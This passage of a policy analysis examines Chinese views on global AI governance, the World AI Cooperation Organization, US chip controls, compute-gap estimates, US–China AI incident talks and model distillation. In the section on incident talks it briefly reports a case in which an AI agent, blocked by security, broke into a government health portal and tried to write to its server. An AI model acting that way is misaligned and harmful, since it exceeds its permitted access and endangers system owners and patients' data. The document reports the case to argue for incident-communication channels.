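If the company had sold the model in B, the joint report's principle would clearly have required it to obey B's law, and B could fine it or block its product. The principle is harder to apply to a free download, because the company may have no customers or offices in B. The sovereignty principle supports both A's argument that it had the right to choose its own governance plan and B's argument that a foreign product broke its laws and injured its people.

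Shared risk assessment could help before the model came out. A common test might show that the model was good at breaking into hospital networks, and A might then ask the company to fix it. But the drafters don't explain who would run the test, whether the company would have to wait for the result, or whether B could see the result and object. Helping to design the test wouldn't make B safer if A could ignore a bad result.

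Emergency contacts could help during the attack, because A's officials could tell B's which model the criminals were probably using and how to defend against it. But they could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. The drafters also address this proposal to "major powers", so if B were a country like Togo, it might not have an emergency contact.

Afterwards the hospital would want compensation. The drafters list the liability of designers, manufacturers and users among their ten key issues, but none of their recommendations deals with it. An international version of Ding's guarantee fund could pay the hospital before anyone settles who was at fault. Ding did not propose an international fund, though, and A's companies would have to be willing to contribute.

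Under international law, B could start from the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. B would have to show that A knew about the danger, and it is unclear whether letting a company publish a model counts as allowing such a use. Results from a shared assessment could prove that A knew, which would make the assessment more valuable to B but also give A a reason to avoid taking part.

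### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, China Daily reported that month. The 29 founding members, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, signed its agreement in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), which brings the total to at least 37.

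The joint report called for a UN body, but this organisation is not one. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Any organisation can adopt those purposes without becoming part of the UN. A specialised agency such as the World Health Organization has a formal agreement with the UN under Article 63 of the Charter, and neither the ministry nor Magliveras mentions one for this organisation. The UN Secretary-General attended the signing, but this had no legal effect.

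Under the founding agreement, one of the organisation's functions is to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI, in Magliveras's account. Chinese officials called the proposed organisation a "useful supplement" to the UN, which would remain the "main channel", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. The General Assembly set the terms of the UN's own Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325 of August 2025, and the Dialogue first met in July 2026. Governments therefore have one more place to discuss AI rules, which adds to the fragmentation that some see as the problem.

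In other ways the organisation is close to what the drafters wanted. It deals only with civilian AI, and its aims include narrowing the AI divide and addressing risks together. Its functions include building capacity, coordinating rules and standards, and matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it. Magliveras's list of functions includes no emergency contact system or means of compensating victims, so the hospital in B would be little better off.

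Any state may apply to join the organisation, so it is not formally exclusive. Magliveras doubts that Western states will want to join, and he calls it a project that China alone devised and has so far carried out. The members' main reasons for joining may have little to do with safety. Ethiopia's technology ministry cited its commitment to AI and to stronger partnerships in the digital sector (Addamah, 2026, *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*).

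China will not have a veto under the voting rules that Magliveras describes. A council of all members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members must attend. If all 37 signatories ratified, 25 would have to attend, and as few as 17 votes could carry a decision. China may still have a lot of influence as host and founder. Members' contributions will follow the classes of the UN's Universal Postal Union, which include a special class for the least developed countries. The council may also accept money from companies and individuals.

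The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, and news reports have not yet mentioned any. Magliveras worries that a three-member organisation could take decisions with one vote. This could happen if two members attended, one abstained and abstentions didn't count. If both voted, they would have to agree.

There is no known detailed assessment of the organisation by the academy or its scholars, though one may exist on the academy's website or in a journal. The joint report came out 20 months before the signing, so it cannot count as an endorsement. It called for a body "under the framework of the United Nations", and it is not known whether the academy considers an independent one in Shanghai good enough.

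## Competition between the United States and China

The 2024 joint report mentions American chip controls by name only once, in its sentence on US policy, which describes them as a way of keeping the United States in the lead. Its later complaints don't name a country, but that description makes the target obvious. The report warns against letting a few countries use advanced chips and critical software as "tools for geopolitical games". It also accuses "some countries" of imposing "technological blockades" to secure leadership by holding back AI elsewhere.

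### Chip controls and the blockade charge

When the US Commerce Department introduced its main export controls in October 2022, it argued that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. The same chip can train a shopping assistant or a system for picking military targets, and the seller can't easily find out which. The controls therefore also affect civilian buyers who have no dealings with the army.

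The joint report doesn't answer this argument because it leaves out military AI altogether. It could have argued that the military risk is exaggerated, or that the risk doesn't justify holding back hospitals and carmakers.

The academy has a stronger case about leadership. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the controls and also addresses the lead. It estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 at the earliest. A defender of the controls could reply that a country with better AI in general will also have better military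 AI. That is plausible, but it would justify restricting almost any Chinese progress in AI, which is what the academy objects to.

"Blockade" is still an exaggeration, because Beijing has also helped keep Nvidia out of China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Chinese suppliers are under pressure to meet up to 80 per cent of domestic demand. Beijing has told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, but another rule confines H200 chips ordered by Chinese customers to use inside China, which leaves those chips with almost no permitted use.

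*China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Washington and American AI companies moved in November 2026 against the smuggling of Nvidia chips, Chinese companies' rental of Nvidia chips abroad, and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese models.

### The August 2026 article

The *Liberation Daily* article by Xu Limei of the academy and Li Xianli is much less combative. It responds to the city Party committee's decision on AI by supporting it and suggesting how to carry it out. The committee adopted the decision at its ninth plenary session as "opinions", which in Chinese official usage are policy instructions.

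They argue that competition in AI is changing in three ways:

- Countries and companies used to compete over single technologies. They now compete over whole ecosystems of computing power, data, models and applications.
- Success depends less on inventing models than on putting them to work in factories, banks, hospitals and cars.
- Competition between companies is turning into competition between the governing capacities of states and cities.

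Xu and Li attribute the United States' early lead in foundation models and computing to its technology companies and chip industry. They say China's strengths are its huge market, many possible uses for AI and complete industrial supply chains, which help it put AI into practice. Caixin Global's commentary *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026), published four months earlier, described the two countries' strengths in almost the same way.

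Their four recommendations for Shanghai are mostly industrial policy and include no specific rules. The first is to support basic research on models, algorithms and chips, and turn the results into products. The second is to build up AI companies and connect them with manufacturing, with research in Shanghai and factories across the Yangtze delta. The third is to open city services, health care, finance and transport to demonstration projects. The fourth is to study AI safety, ethics, transparency and data protection, develop a governance model suited to a very large city, and use the World AI Conference to work with foreign cities, companies and researchers.

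Xu and Li also don't mention the US export controls, although these are a large part of why Shanghai needs its own chips. The US government has also acted against two of the three local companies they praise. The Commerce Department put SenseTime on a trade blacklist in 2019, and the Pentagon listed Hesai as a Chinese military company in 2024. Perhaps Xu and Li thought that a city could do little about American policy, or that their readers already knew all this.

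Another academy researcher, Zhao Xuemei, shares their emphasis on industry. She is one of the people quoted in a July 2026 China Daily article, where she expects breakthroughs in industrial uses of AI in the next few years, with Shanghai leading in humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The academy's repost credits the article to "Zhao Xuemei and others", but the byline names a reporter, Shi Jing. The remarks about a "self-reliant ecosystem" for Chinese chips are Shi's, so they are not evidence of Zhao's views.

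### The size of the American lead

Xu and Li give no figures for the American lead in computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated part of it. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) compare Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs to estimate roughly how much power the computers at the Horinger campus can use, since the size and number of a building's cooling units show how much heat it can get rid of. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips the buildings probably contained. They estimate that the campus is running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an Nvidia H100, the chip usually used for comparison.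 Together, the campus's chips match about 81,000 H100s, or about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2.

The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another campus in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 11 per cent of Colossus 2.

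Comparing two sites is a poor way to compare two countries, since China could spread its chips over many smaller sites. Production figures avoid this problem. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. But Nvidia sells to the whole world, and Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, so this ratio probably exaggerates the gap between the countries.

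The gap is much smaller in total data-centre capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) gives figures of 56 gigawatts for the United States and just over 24 for China. This measure probably overstates China's relative capacity for AI computing, because it includes ordinary data centres and counts electricity rather than calculations, and Huawei's chips perform fewer calculations per watt. The true ratio for AI computing is likely to lie between the two estimates.

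The Council on Foreign Relations goes further and claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of one twenty-fifth, since a hundredfold increase from that level would give Huawei four times Nvidia's present output.

Xu and Li are therefore right that the United States leads in computing, but an early start only partly explains that lead. Cottier and Bye blame the export controls for Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency. This supports the joint report's claim that American policy is holding back Chinese AI, though not its view that the policy is unjustified.

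The gap in models is narrower. Caixin's *中美建立AI对话机制意义深远* (2026), a column by Chen Changhua, cites a ranking in which 16 of the 27 most capable language models are American and nine are Chinese, with American models in the top few places. Chen also thinks China is probably ahead in applying AI, since it has the world's largest robot market and a strong robot industry. But robot sales don't show how much AI has improved the factories that buy them, so there is less evidence for a Chinese lead in applying AI than for an American lead in models.

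### Governance as a competitive advantage

Xu and Li claim that a country will be better placed in AI if it combines innovation with safe, reliable, open and inclusive governance. They don't explain how, but clear rules could help by speeding up adoption. Suppose two cities have equally good companies making software that reads medical scans. One city has clear tests and rules on who pays for mistakes, so its hospitals buy the software this year. In the other, hospitals wait because nobody knows who would be liable. The first city's companies get customers and experience sooner. If the first city's tests took two years, though, the other city would have the advantage.

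The meaning of the claim depends on what "governance" includes. Xu and Li list policy support, infrastructure, training and industrial planning among the ways countries compete. If all of these count as governance, the claim is almost true by definition, since a state that builds data centres and trains engineers will usually do better at AI. If governance means rules on safety, ethics and data, the claim is more interesting, but the article offers no evidence for it.

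Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, points out that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and largely caught up with the United States during that time. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, developers must ask a model thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, and it must answer at least 90 per cent "correctly". Some companies waited months for approval, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications. Some of the practical focus that Xu and Li admire may therefore have come from companies avoiding censorship.

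Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, denies that regulation caused China to catch up. He thinks capital, research talent and computing power matter far more than policy, but he believes the way China regulated limited the damage. The government issued narrow rules quickly, revised them often and left many details to technical standards that companies helped to write. Officials also learned a lot about the technology from years of meetings with developers.

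This supports the claim that a country can regulate AI heavily and still compete, which is weaker than Xu and Li's claim. Sheehan comes closest to their position when he argues that checking companies' claims can increase public confidence and so encourage people to use AI. He does not measure that effect, which would have to outweigh the cost of the checks for regulation to be an advantage.

President Trump took the opposite view from Xu and Li in May 2026, when he put off signing an order on AI testing because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Chen's column is also hard to reconcile with their claim. He argues that neither country, however worried, will slow down unless the two agree on how to regulate AI. If good governance helped a country win, that country would have a reason to adopt it without waiting for its rival. Both views could be right about different measures.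 Clear liability rules may help the country that adopts them, while delaying a powerful model for more safety tests may mostly help that country's competitors.

### Talks on AI incidents

The joint report asked major powers to set up emergency contacts and to "properly manage competition". According to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), U.S. and Chinese officials had already held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before the report came out. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

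One of CCTV's examples shows how such a channel could help. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gathering Australian medical data ran into a security block, broke into a government health portal and tried to write to the server. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have needed to know quickly whether they were facing an American attack or a malfunction. A call could have helped, but only if the Americans knew what had happened and the Chinese believed them.

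A China Daily editorial in November 2026 called it contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. But Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 while the United States and its allies were restricting exports to the Soviet Union, and rivals that distrust each other need a hotline more than friends do.

The talks may move on to harder subjects. Gilad Abiri, writing for Caixin on 24 November, wants the two countries to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

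SASS scholars have not been prominent in the public debate about these talks. In *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition*, Zhao Minghao (2026) of Fudan University, also in Shanghai, recommends gradual dialogue on separate topics.

### The distillation dispute

The academy has been just as quiet about distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called the practice "the core" of the companies' AI strategy, as Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports. Fudan University's account of Shanghai's AI industry lists two of the six, MiniMax and StepFun, among the city's model developers, so the academy's researchers have good reason to take an interest. They may have written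 about distillation in internal briefings.

Feng and colleagues (2026), in *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责，商务部*, report that China's Commerce Ministry said the US accusation about AI distillation had no basis in fact or law and threatened countermeasures. They also quote An Bo, an AI professor in Singapore, as arguing that Chinese companies caught up largely by using scarce chips more efficiently. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, finds detailed descriptions of distillation in Chinese academic and industry papers, including distillation from leading models without permission. The two accounts can both be true, since a company short of chips has a reason both to use them efficiently and to distill other models. The papers also don't show how much distillation contributed to any one company's best model.

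The fullest Chinese reply comes from Wang Yuntao, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which helped launch the 2024 joint report. In *蒸馏之争，争的是智能时代的发展权*, Wang (2026) applies the blockade argument to distillation and blames the dispute on American chip controls. He rightly notes that internet addresses and account records may show who collected a model's answers, but not whether anyone trained a model on them.

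His own evidence is weaker. He cites a test by his employer in which Chinese models' answers did not closely resemble those of a leading American model. Yet he has just argued that nobody can work out a model's training data from its outputs. He also accuses the Americans of double standards because Nvidia trained models on material from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows this, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

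Wang wants the US–China dialogue to define unauthorised mass extraction and to separate commercial disputes from national security. This will be harder than agreeing to report accidents. Both governments want to hear about a runaway AI agent, but a strict rule on distillation would mostly protect American companies, and a loose one would mostly help their Chinese competitors.
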